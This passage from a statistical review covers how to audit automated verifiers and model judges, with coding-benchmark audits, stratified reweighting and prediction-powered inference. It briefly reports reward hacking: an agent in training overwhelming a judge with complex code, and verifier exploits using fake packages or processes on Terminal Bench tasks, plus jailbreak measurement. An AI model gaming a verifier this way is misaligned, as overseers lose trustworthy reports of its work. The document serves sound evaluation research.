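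Even the 0.9% figure is one minus precision, not the false positive rate, because the sample contains only patches that passed. If the tests had also rejected 600 wrong patches from the same models, the false positive rate would be 12 out of 612, or 2%. With only 50 rejected, it would be 12 out of 62, or 19%.

The error rate here depends at least as much on what counts as "wrong". Of the 1,344 patches, 542 (40%) gave a different result from the reference solution on some stated requirement. Two model judges agreed that 47 were wrong, and a stricter model review confirmed 12 and left 15 undecided. No human labelled any of them. Rajan regards the 12 as a minimum and cites another project, TestJack, which refuted 43.5% of passing attempts on DeepSWE using different models and a different rule for confirming an error.

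Human review doesn't always settle whether a patch is correct. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, checked patches from three systems that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports their counts. Of 877 passing patches, 68 (7.8%) failed when the team ran all of the projects' own tests instead of the benchmark's selection. Newly generated tests showed that 260 behaved differently from the human fix. The team inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. Depending on those 51, between 29% and 95% of the inspected patches were wrong. This range resembles the one for the 500 tasks, but it comes from missing labels rather than unexamined cases.

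To estimate both error rates, an audit needs patches that failed the tests as well as patches that passed, preferably from randomly chosen tasks. Datacurve's audit came closest to this. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company drew 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 30 from DeepSWE, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge the patches. The article reports that SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE.

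Those phrases are ambiguous. "Rejected correct ones 24% of the time" suggests 24% of the correct patches, but people also use such wording to mean 24% of all patches. If half of the patches were correct, the second reading would mean that the tests rejected 48% of the correct ones and accepted 17% of the wrong ones. The results also cover only 30 tasks per benchmark, however many patches were tested on each task. Datacurve was also comparing its own product with a competitor.

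### The audits side by side

| Selection rule | Unit counted | Figure | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently | Task | 59.4% flawed | Between 16.4% and 88.8% of all 500 tasks are flawed; says little about lenient tests |
| SWE-Bench Pro: 286 tasks flagged by a filter | Task | 200 or 249 broken | At least 27% or 34% of all 731 tasks are broken, depending on the reviewers |
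| SWE-Bench Pro: 100 random tasks | Task | Lenient tests the most common problem | Lenient tests are probably common in the whole benchmark, by that author's standard |
| SWE-Bench Pro: all 731 tasks | Task | 66% repaired or removed | About a third had a defect beyond the grading files; not a rate of wrong verdicts |
| SWE-bench Verified: 49 tasks from two projects | Task, for a given attacker | 22.4% or 57.8% accept a patch that differs from the fix | These suites have gaps that an attacker can find; no estimate for the other ten projects |
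| SWE-Bench Pro V2: 100 tasks sampled across projects | Task, for a given attacker | 23% accept a wrong patch | Roughly 16% to 32% of the repaired tasks are open to this attacker, and more if unsettled cases count |
| SWE-bench Verified: passing patches from three systems | Passing patch | 68 of 877 fail wider tests | At least 7.8% of these passing patches are wrong; no false positive rate |
| DeepSWE: passing patches from five leading models | Passing patch | 12 of 1,344 judged wrong | About 1% or more of these passes are wrong, by a strict standard; no false positive rate |
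| SWE-Bench Pro: all patches by ten model configurations on 30 random tasks | Patch, passing or failing | 8.5% wrongly accepted, 24% wrongly rejected | Rough error rates for ordinary submissions, once the denominators are clear |

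## How can an enriched audit be reweighted to the target distribution?

An auditor can oversample hard cases and still estimate a verifier's everyday error rates, as long as every output in the target distribution had a known chance of entering the audit. Most methods for this come from survey statistics, where researchers often interview more people from small groups than a random sample would contain.

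### Designing the audit

The order of the steps matters, because an auditor can't go back and do the early ones once labelling has begun.

1. Define the target distribution as a list of outputs, such as everything a model produced in one week.
2. Run the verifier on the whole list, which gives the exact numbers of accepted and rejected outputs.
3. Divide the list into strata, using only features that are visible before gold labelling, such as the type of answer or the verifier's score.
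4. Decide how many outputs to label in each stratum, and draw them at random.
5. Label them, without showing the annotators the verdict.
6. Count each labelled output N_h / n_h times, where N_h is the size of its stratum and n_h is the number labelled there.

Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, propose much the same sequence for testing image classifiers. They form the strata from a prediction of where the classifier will err. The prediction doesn't have to be accurate. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends using a classifier's scores to form strata when estimating how much rule-breaking content a platform's moderators miss. It points out that a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but cannot bias it, because people still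 label a random sample from every stratum.

Every stratum does need some labels. If the auditor skips one, no weighting of the others can make up for it.

The chance of selection may also vary from output to output. For example, a company might send a conversation to a human reviewer with a probability that depends on a model judge's score. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a plain average of cases selected this way can stay wrong no matter how many cases are reviewed. The average becomes usable if the company records each case's selection probability, weights the case by the inverse of that probability, and never lets the probability fall below a fixed minimum.

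### Weights and ratios

The basic formula is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

estimated number of false positives = Σ z_i / π_i

The sum is over the labelled outputs, where z_i is 1 if output i is a false positive and 0 otherwise, and π_i is the output's inclusion probability. An output with a 1-in-300 chance of selection enters one audit in 300 on average and counts as 300 when it does, so its average count across repeated audits is one.

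With random sampling inside strata, π_i is n_h / N_h, and the formula becomes the stratified estimator:

estimated number of false positives = Σ N_h · p̂_h

Here p̂_h is the share of the labelled outputs in stratum h that are false positives. In the earlier example of 100,000 outputs, the auditor labelled 300 from each stratum, and pooling them gave a false positive rate of 44% instead of the true 4.6%. Weighting the same labels gives 4.6% on average.

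| Stratum | Outputs | Labelled | Weight | False positives expected among the labelled | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90,000 | 300 | 300 | 1.33 | 400 |
| Borderline | 9,000 | 300 | 30 | 33.3 | 1,000 |
| Exploit-like | 1,000 | 300 | 3.33 | 216 | 720 |
| All | 100,000 | 900 | | 251 | 2,120 |

The verifier's error rates are ratios, so each needs two weighted totals:

false positive rate = weighted false positives / weighted wrong outputs

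recall = weighted true positives / weighted correct outputs

precision = weighted true positives / weighted accepted outputs

On average, the weighted totals match the true totals. A ratio of two estimates has a small bias, but that bias becomes negligible relative to the sampling error as the audit grows.

Dividing the weighted true positives by the weighted number of accepted outputs estimates precision with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.7 percentage points. The auditor also knows the exact number of accepted outputs, 54,410, because the verifier has judged every output, but dividing by this number instead raises the standard error to 4.8 points. If the sample happens to contain too many correct ordinary outputs, the weighted true positives and the weighted accepted outputs both come out too high, and the two errors largely cancel. With a fixed denominator,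 the error in the true positives carries over into the precision figure. The exact number is safe to use with false positives, since dividing the estimated false positives by 54,410 and subtracting the result from 1 also gives a standard error of 0.7 points.

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) shows the method working on real data. Its classifier looks for paragraphs about wages, which are a minority, in notes of a central bank's conversations with firms. The researchers compared random sampling with weighted sampling from ten strata based on the classifier's score, repeating each 1,000 times. The recall estimates from both methods centred on the true value of 95%, but stratifying reduced their spread from 0.034 to 0.014. It reduced the spread of the precision estimates less, from 0.045 to 0.036.

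### Where to spend the labels

For the share of all outputs that are false positives, the sampling variance is:

variance = Σ (N_h / N)² · p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h · (1 − n_h / N_h)

Here N is the total number of outputs and p_h is the true share of false positives in stratum h. The last factor matters only if the auditor labels a large part of a stratum. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

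In the example, false positives make up 2.12% of all outputs, and 300 labels per stratum give a standard error of 0.38 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 1.37% to 2.87%, or 1,370 to 2,870 false positives. A simple random sample of 900 outputs would have a standard error of 0.48 points.

The ordinary stratum, which probably supplies only one or two of the audit's 251 false positives, accounts for about 81% of the variance. Exploit-like outputs receive a third of the labels but contribute less than 1% of the variance.

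Neyman allocation, the best way to divide labels among strata, makes n_h proportional to N_h · √(p_h(1 − p_h)). It gives more labels to large strata and to strata where the outcome is hard to predict.

| How the auditor divides 900 labels | Ordinary | Borderline | Exploit-like | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample, no strata | about 810 | about 81 | about 9 | 0.48 |
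| In proportion to stratum size | 810 | 81 | 9 | 0.41 |
| Equally | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0.38 |
| Neyman allocation | 582 | 275 | 44 | 0.31 |
| Too few for ordinary outputs | 100 | 700 | 100 | 0.61 |

In the last row, the auditor assumes that the verifier almost never errs on ordinary outputs, and the result is worse than a simple random sample. Fogliato and colleagues show that proportional allocation is never worse than random sampling when strata are large. They also show that Neyman allocation is at least as good as proportional allocation, but only if the auditor knows how variable each stratum is. In one of their image datasets, Neyman allocation gave too few labels to images on which the classifier was confident, because those images turned out to vary considerably. Depending on the dataset, the benefit of stratifying ranged from a tenfold reduction in labels to no reduction.

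An auditor seldom knows the variability within each stratum in advance. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) consider Neyman allocation generally infeasible for this reason. They instead allocate labels in proportion to stratum size, favour cases within each stratum whose scores suggest an error, and weight each case by the inverse of its selection probability. One of the classifiers they tested errs on only 0.44% of cases. On a set of handwritten digits with a 1% error rate, 100 labels chosen this way gave a mean squared error about one-ninth that of random sampling. On a breast cancer dataset, using the scores without strata was slightly worse than random sampling, and adding the strata corrected this.

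The auditor could instead label a small pilot sample, use it to estimate each stratum's variability, and then allocate the remaining labels. *TS-Neyman* (2026) treats allocation as a sequential problem, since the labels that reveal a stratum's variability also go into the final estimate. This double use can make confidence intervals less reliable. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tried a cautious form of pilot allocation on 19 question-answering systems. It reduced the error for 17 of them compared with an allocation based on scores alone, but the nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. On human preference data, it beat the simpler method in only one of eight configurations. They suggest starting with proportional sampling within score strata.

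That is sensible advice for an overall average, but in the example it would leave only nine labels for exploit-like outputs. An auditor who also wants to know how the verifier handles exploits has to set a minimum number of labels for each stratum and accept a less precise overall rate. The best allocation also depends on which error the auditor is measuring. For estimating the share of outputs that are false negatives, it is about 702 ordinary outputs, 191 borderline ones and 7 exploit-like ones.

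Unequal sampling helps most with measures that depend on rare cases. In *Needle in a Haystack* (2020), methods that favoured informative cases estimated the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, clearly faster than random or stratified sampling on five of six datasets. Their advantage was smaller for accuracy.

### A single error that counts as 300

Each ordinary false positive in the equal-allocation audit adds 300 to the estimated total and about 0.65 percentage points to the false positive rate. The expected number is 1.33, but a real audit finds a whole number. If the other two strata come out exactly as expected, the possible results are:

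| Ordinary false positives found | Chance | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 1,720 |
| 1 | 35% | 2,020 |
| 2 | 23% | 2,320 |
| 3 or more | 15% | 2,620 or more |

The result is most misleading when an audit finds no errors in its sample of the ordinary stratum. The variance formula then treats that stratum as error-free, and the standard error drops from 0.38 to 0.17 points. The confidence interval runs from about 1,400 to 2,040, which excludes the true total of 2,120. Roughly a quarter of audits with this design would therefore report a figure that is too low and seems unusually precise.

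The auditor should use the rule of three rather than treat the false positive rate among ordinary outputs as zero. With no false positives in a sample of 300, the rate could still be as high as 1%, or 900 of the 90,000 ordinary outputs. A fair report would estimate 1,720 false positives and add that the ordinary outputs may contain up to 900 more.

The auditor can also reduce the problem by labeling only accepted outputs, since only these can be false positives and the verdicts are already available. The verifier accepted 49,400 of the ordinary outputs. Drawing all 300 labels from these lowers the chance of finding no false positives from 26% to about 9%, and if none are found, it lowers the upper limit on their number from 900 to 494. The auditor still needs some labels for rejected outputs, because recall and the false positive rate depend on how many rejected outputs are correct.

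Large weights also magnify labelling mistakes. If annotators wrongly mark 1% of correct outputs as incorrect, the 49,000 correct ordinary outputs that the verifier accepts would produce about 490 spurious false positives, more than the 400 real ones. When a single label represents 300 outputs, it is worth having a second annotator check it, along with a random selection of the labels that mark no error. Checking only the labels that mark an error would push the estimate down.

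Analysts sometimes cap the largest weights to keep one case from dominating the estimate. Capping makes the estimate less variable but biases it. In this audit, a cap of 100 would cut the ordinary stratum's contribution from 400 false positives to 133.

### Weighting a sample after it has been drawn

An auditor who drew a simple random sample can still stratify it afterwards, which is called post-stratification. Suppose a random sample of 900 outputs includes 12 exploit-like ones instead of the expected 9, and 9 of the 12 are false positives. Each sampled output has a weight of about 111, so the auditor would estimate 1,333 exploit-like outputs, 1,000 of them false positives. But the auditor can count the exploit-like outputs in the full list, and there are only 1,000. Giving those 12 outputs a weight of 83.3 each lowers the estimate to 750 false positives, close to the true 720.

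On average, post-stratification is about as precise as proportional allocation, with a standard error of roughly 0.41 points here. It requires the feature to be available for every output in the target distribution and enough labelled outputs in each group. It also can't correct for hand-picking within a group. If the auditor chose the most suspicious borderline outputs, they would still not represent the borderline group, even with the group weighted correctly.

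### Adding cheap predictions

An auditor can often get a rough prediction for every output, perhaps from a second verifier. The difference estimator adds up the predictions and uses the gold labels to correct the total:

estimated number of false positives = Σ ẑ_i (all outputs) + Σ (z_i − ẑ_i) / π_i (labelled outputs)

Here ẑ_i is the prediction for output i. Machine learning researchers usually call this approach prediction-powered inference (PPI), and Fogliato and colleagues note that the two are identical when estimating an average.

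Suppose a second model judge examines all the accepted outputs in the example and flags 2,600 as probably wrong. It catches 1,500 of the verifier's 2,120 false positives and misses the other 620, so counting its flags overstates the total. Correcting the count with 900 random gold labels gives 2,120 on average, with a standard error of 0.44 points, compared with 0.48 from the labels alone.

The gain is small because the second judge is often wrong. The PPI++ refinement multiplies the predictions by a factor that reflects how useful they are. A factor of zero means they aren't used. The best factor here is about 0.57, which lowers the standard error to 0.37 points.

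Augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW) extends the idea to unequal inclusion probabilities and to predictions from any statistical model:

estimated share = (1/N) Σ [ m_i + (R_i / π_i)(z_i − m_i) ]

The sum covers all N outputs. m_i is the predicted probability that output i is a false positive, and R_i is 1 if the auditor labelled output i and 0 otherwise. The prediction for an output must not depend on that output's own gold label. Analysts usually ensure this by splitting the outputs into groups and predicting each group with a model fitted to the others. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that AIPW is considered safe because bad predictions miss a possible gain in precision but don't introduce bias.

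A prediction can also be used to form strata, and using it for a correction as well adds little. If the auditor in the example stratifies by the second judge's flag and samples in proportion to stratum size, the standard error is 0.37 points, the same as with the best version of PPI++. When Liu and colleagues divided the outputs in real evaluations into ten strata by score, adding the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5% in their main comparisons. Strata are easier to explain and check, so an auditor who can still choose the sample should probably start with them. PPI is more useful when somebody has already drawn a random sample without strata.

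### Carrying error rates to new data

Developers often measure a verifier's error rates once and then use them to correct its verdicts on other data. Suppose the verifier accepts a share a of some new outputs. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from epidemiology, estimates the share that are really correct:

share correct = (a − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the example, the verifier accepts 54.41% of outputs. With the true recall of 96.7% and false positive rate of 4.6%, the formula correctly returns 54.1%.

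*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends this correction for model judges and gives confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in both error rates. Its main argument is that the correction still works when the share of correct outputs differs between the labelled calibration set and the new data. In one simulation, half of the new outputs were correct, while the share in the calibration set ranged from 25% to 75%. The correction remained unbiased across that range, but PPI did not.

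As the paper states, this result assumes that the judge accepts the same share of correct outputs, and the same share of wrong ones, in both datasets. A change in the proportion of outputs that are correct doesn't break this assumption, but a change in difficulty within either class does. Applying the example verifier's overall rates to two new sets of outputs shows the difference.

| New outputs | Really correct | Accepted by the verifier | Corrected estimate |
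|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer correct, same mix within each class | 20.0% | 23.0% | 20.0% |
| Same share correct, but 8,100 ordinary wrong outputs replaced by exploit-like ones | 54.1% | 60.8% | 61.1% |

In the second case, the correction is slightly worse than the raw verdicts.

Rates from an enriched audit cause much larger errors. Correcting the original 54.41% acceptance rate with the pooled audit's 90% recall and 44% false positive rate gives an estimate of 23% correct. The true figure is 54%, so the uncorrected acceptance rate was a much better estimate.

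Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the exact size of the error in large samples. In the terms used here, it is:

error = [θ · (change in recall) + (1 − θ) · (change in false positive rate)] / (old recall − old false positive rate)

θ is the true share of correct outputs in the new data, and each change is the new rate minus the old one. A change in θ alone causes no error, which confirms the claim in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. A fall in recall can also cancel out a rise in the false positive rate, so a correction may look right by luck. The denominator is small for a weak verifier, and dividing by it magnifies any mismatch.

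The same danger affects pass-or-fail tests. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a judge's verdicts on a large dataset to certify that a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. They estimate the judge's error rates from a small labelled set and use them to convert the failure limit into a limit on the share of outputs the judge may flag. They then tighten this second limit to allow for uncertainty in the estimates. This controls the risk of certifying a bad model, provided both datasets come from the same distribution.

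Suppose, however, that the labelled set contains only obvious failures. The judge flags 95% of them and 10% of good outputs, so a 25% limit on the true failure rate becomes a limit of about 31% on the flag rate. If the judge catches only 60% of ordinary failures, it will flag 27.5% of outputs from a model that fails 35% of the time. With a large enough calibration set, the safety margin is too small to prevent the test from certifying that model.

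A poster for *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* offers a partial remedy by correcting each stratum with its own error rates and then averaging the results. This handles differences between strata, such as short and long responses, but each stratum needs gold labels for both correct and wrong outputs, and its error rates must be the same in the new data.

Gold labels drawn at random from the new data avoid the assumption. They also make PPI a good choice, because the calibration set then has the same mix as the target. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples under these conditions. The difference may not be large. With 900 random labels in the example, the standard error for the share of correct outputs is about 0.66 points for PPI,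 0.70 for Rogan–Gladen and 1.66 for the labels alone. The two papers favour different methods mainly because Chen, Lu and colleagues assume labels from the target distribution, while the other paper allows them to come from elsewhere.

### Judging what agents do

Ameur and colleagues tested these methods on AI agents. A model judge reads the record of an agent's actions, called a trajectory, and decides whether the agent succeeded. Some trajectories may be much harder to judge than others. Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of trajectories but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. An agent that takes more steps would therefore get less credit for the same success.

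In a simulated comparison of four agents, the Rogan–Gladen correction used the judge's exact average error rates on the calibration data, so sampling error in those rates could not explain a failure. The average error in the corrected success rate still reached 24.5 percentage points for one agent. Nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true success rate less than 2% of the time, and the correction never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 attempts. AIPW with randomly selected human labels kept the average error below 0.3 percentage points for every agent.

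Correcting separately for each kind of trajectory should help, so Ameur and colleagues tried it in another simulation. They divided trajectories into 48 cells by length (four groups), type of task (four) and number of tool calls (three). They used a cell's own error rates if it had at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures, and pooled rates otherwise.

| Calibration labels | Share of target trajectories in cells with enough labels | Average error of cell-by-cell correction |
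|---|---|---|
| 600 | 21% | 0.188 |
| 1,200 | 42% | 0.158 |
| 2,400 | 64% | 0.119 |
| 4,800 | 81% | 0.077 |

Even with 4,800 labels, a fifth of the target lacked adequate coverage because the calibration data contained few trajectories of the kinds the agent often produced. Labelling a random 12% of the agent's own trajectories and applying AIPW reduced the average error to between 0.018 and 0.020.

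Ameur and colleagues do not give the number of target trajectories, so we can't directly compare how many labels the two approaches needed. But a plain average of 500 random labels would have an average error of at most about 0.018. AIPW is normally at least as precise, so the random audit probably needed no more than about 500 labels for each agent. A few hundred labels from the target distribution seem to have been more useful than several thousand from a different one. However, the trajectories were partly synthetic, and the size of the advantage will depend on how much real agents differ.

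Allocating labels carefully mattered much less in these simulations. Uniform random auditing had a variance only 7.7% higher than the best possible allocation. A pilot-based allocation removed almost none of that difference with 20,000 trajectories and most of it with 500,000.

Stopping early caused more trouble. When the auditor recalculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every trajectory, all the intervals contained the true value in only 54% of simulated audits. An auditor who keeps labelling until the result looks convincing needs a confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals that remains valid however often someone checks it. In the same simulations, every interval in the sequence contained the true value in 99.5% of audits.

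### Sharing error rates between models

A common shortcut is to label one model's outputs, estimate the judge's error rates from them, and apply those rates to other models. Fiedler (2026) tested this shortcut in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* by comparing the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. The judges were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. The figures below are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

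| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw verdicts | Shared error rates | Separate error rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

In biology, the shared correction turned a real advantage for Gemma 3 into a large and apparently certain disadvantage. With Mistral Large as the judge, the 95% confidence interval ran from −49 to −19 points. The raw verdicts also put the wrong model ahead, but by less. Estimating the rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval, −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful. PPI++, which also used separate labels for each model, got the direction right but gave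 a difference nearly three times too large.

Both judges were poor at marking Gemma 3's biology answers. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by J, which is recall minus the false positive rate. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts contain no information. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but 0.09 on Gemma 3's. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies every other error.

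Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and being suspicious of shared error rates if the values differ. The biology comparison would have failed this check, but the mathematics comparison would have passed because the confidence intervals for the difference in J included zero. Even so, the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead in mathematics when the two models were practically equal.

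The formula from Ameur and colleagues suggests one way this can happen. If a judge is more lenient towards one model, its recall and false positive rate may both be 5 points higher for that model, which leaves J unchanged. With a J of 0.4, the shared correction would still overstate the model's accuracy by 12.5 points. An auditor should therefore compare recall and the false positive rate separately, which requires gold labels from every model in the comparison. Fiedler acknowledges that this removes much of the shortcut's saving.

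## What can be concluded from cases that cannot be reweighted?

Reweighting a case requires knowing the probability that it would be included in the audit. That probability is usually unknown for an exploit that a tester wrote by hand, found by adversarial search or saved from an earlier training run. The exploit may also fall outside the target distribution, because the model under audit might never produce it.

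Ray's experiments showed that an attack's success rate depends on the search as well as on the verifier. If 60 of a tester's 80 wrong outputs fool the verifier, the success rate is 75%. Converting that into a population rate would require knowing how many ordinary outputs each of the 80 represents, and no formula can supply those numbers.

Studies of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a language model to comply with harmful requests, have the same problem. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that jailbreak success rates can be compared only if researchers first specify which distribution of requests, and which conditions, the rates describe. In one test they sent each of 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times without any jailbreak, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study that sent each request once had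 reported 31%. The two figures measure different quantities, and the studies also used different judges and sampling settings.

Hand-picked outputs can enter a population estimate if they come from the target list. Suppose a developer searches the logs of 100,000 outputs and finds 60 false positives. Each counts once, because it represents only itself. The developer then draws 1,000 of the other 99,940 outputs at random and finds 20 more false positives, which represent about 2,000. The total estimate is about 2,060. Without the random sample, the developer would know only that the list contains at least 60 false positives. An exploit written by hand would not add to that minimum, because it isn't on the list.

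### What a found exploit does establish

One reproducible exploit proves that the verifier has a fault. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent in training experiments learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed a model judge and made it accept wrong results. Adding a check on the style of the outputs stopped the exploit. We can conclude that the judge had this fault and that the check fixed it without knowing how often the exploit occurs.

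Rerunning the exploit shows whether a patch works, provided that the auditor also reruns correct outputs. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, used a relatively weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to attack and repair the verifiers of 102 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench. They tested the repaired verifiers with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5. When they left out the checks that protect legitimate solutions, attacks succeeded slightly less often (58% of attempts instead of 63%), but the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 91% to 71%.

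The exploits an auditor finds also set a lower limit on the number of distinct weaknesses in a verifier, as long as outputs that exploit the same weakness are counted only once. One task asks an agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Zeng and colleagues report three ways to cheat on it, using fake software packages, a fake process or a fake copy of the program that lists the resolutions. A repair aimed at one may leave the others open, so the verifier has at least three weaknesses.

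Software testers have borrowed a method from ecology to estimate how likely further testing is to reveal new kinds of failure. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats each kind of failure as a species. If 500 random tests reveal 12 kinds of failure, and 5 of those kinds appeared exactly once, the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is about 5 in 500, or 1%. The estimate applies only to further tests from the same random generator, so it does not give the chance that a model in training will find a new exploit.

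A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that this result is evidence of a strong system only if the search would succeed more often against a weak system than against a strong one. Suppose a search finds an exploit in 90% of weak verifiers and 10% of strong ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the verifier is weak fall by a factor of nine. If it would succeed against 90% of both, finding nothing leaves the odds unchanged. An auditor can get some idea of these rates by first running the search on verifiers with planted faults, like the ones Ray used.

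### Cases that fooled one verifier

A test set built from verifier A's false positives gives A a false positive rate of 100%, even if another verifier, B, is no better overall. If each accepts 5% of wrong outputs, and both accept the same 2% of wrong outputs, B's rate on that set is 40%. A set built from B's false positives would swap the two rates.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this kind of bias with 18 language models. They took four standard test sets, removed the items that simple classifiers built on one model could answer easily, and tested all 18 models on the rest. Nearly every model dropped several places in the ranking when the filter was built on that model, and none rose.

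Filtering also has two side effects that matter for audits. On MNLI, a test with three possible answers, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after the researchers filtered with the strongest model. The scores were then so close together that a few items could change the ranking. Stronger filters also left more items on which the human annotators had disagreed, so a comparison on such a set relies heavily on the least certain gold labels.

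### The dispute over adversarial test sets

Language researchers argued over adversarial test sets when models began to match human scores on the standard tests. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes an early attempt to make a harder test, in which models judge whether one sentence follows from another. People wrote examples that a current model would get wrong but another person would get right. The researchers found that non-experts were very good at spotting models' weaknesses, and they intended the set to challenge future models too.

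Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, replied that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A new model can top the ranking merely by making different mistakes from the model the examples were chosen to fool, because few items in the set would expose the new mistakes. Selecting for failures can also remove every item that tests a skill the old model already had. Bowman and Dahl wanted better-designed ordinary test sets with more reliable labels.

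Their alternative requires a lot of data, as they acknowledge. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% accuracy takes about a hundred times as much data as detecting one from 80% to 81%. Auditors of good verifiers have much the same problem, since a random sample contains few errors to study.

*Dynabench* (2021), which presents a platform for collecting adversarial examples, accepts part of the criticism. It recommends keeping the examples from every earlier round, collecting new ones against several models at once, and adding natural examples so that an evaluation covers both average and worst cases. It concedes that nothing can guarantee a fair test of future models.

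The two camps also read the evidence on target-model dependence differently. *Dynabench* infers that this dependence was not yet a big problem, because results on the *Adversarial NLI* examples did not vary dramatically between models. Phang and colleagues later found that RoBERTa-Large, the target in the second and third rounds, scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored near chance. They also found that adversarial sets were harder for models in general. They had few such datasets to examine, and their verdict was mixed.

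*Dynabench* draws too strong a conclusion from one figure. People wrote the collected examples in order to fool the models, and human checkers confirmed that between 33% and 44% of the examples had done so. The paper takes this as clear evidence that language processing is "far from solved".

Bowman and Dahl's objection applies strongly to verifier audits that use adversarial cases to rank verifiers, but only weakly to audits that use them to find faults. They suggest a fairer contest, in which testers attack several systems and compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each. They would run such contests occasionally, alongside an ordinary benchmark, which is close to what *Dynabench* recommends.

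### Cases chosen on one noisy verdict

Some verifiers give different verdicts on the same output when run more than once. An auditor who keeps the outputs that such a verifier wrongly accepted in a single run will collect some that it almost always accepts and others that it accepted by chance. The verifier will wrongly accept fewer of these outputs in a second run, even if nothing has changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

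Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, illustrate this with a large pile of fair coins. If you flip every coin ten times, a few will land heads each time. Those few look like two-headed coins, but flipping them again would show that they are not.

The effect can be large. In the main example from Engstrom and colleagues, image classifiers scored 11.7 percentage points lower on a new version of ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, than on the original. The builders of the new version had matched its photographs to the old ones by the share of annotators who agreed with each label. They measured that share with only about ten annotators per photograph, so some new photographs reached the required level by luck and were harder to recognise than the old ones. Engstrom and colleagues measured agreement again with 40 annotators and corrected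 for the bias, which left 3.6 points of the drop unexplained.

A noisy verifier might have a 2% chance of accepting each of 950 wrong outputs and a 60% chance of accepting each of another 50. One run would accept about 19 from the large group and 30 from the small one, or 49 in total. If the auditor keeps those 49 and runs the same verifier on them again, it will accept only about 18 (38%). A developer who had installed a useless patch between the runs might believe that it had fixed more than 60% of the failures.

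Real judges vary a lot in how noisy they are. Ayyagari (*Pinned and Still Unstable*, 2026) ran four model judges ten times on identical inputs, with the settings that should make them most consistent. The share of verdicts that flipped between runs ranged from 0.13% for one judge to 9.7% for another. The main judge flipped about 5% of the time overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports a test in which 21.2% of outcomes changed on a rerun, although the two models being compared were deliberately chosen to be closely matched. By contrast, a judge in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave the same verdict all eight times on 91% of 774 cases.

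An exact string matcher always gives the same verdict on the same output, but gold labels are noisy, so an apparent false positive may disappear when someone relabels the output.

The safest method is to choose cases using the first verdict, then measure the failure rate only from new runs. To judge a patch, the auditor should run the old and new versions equally often on the selected cases.

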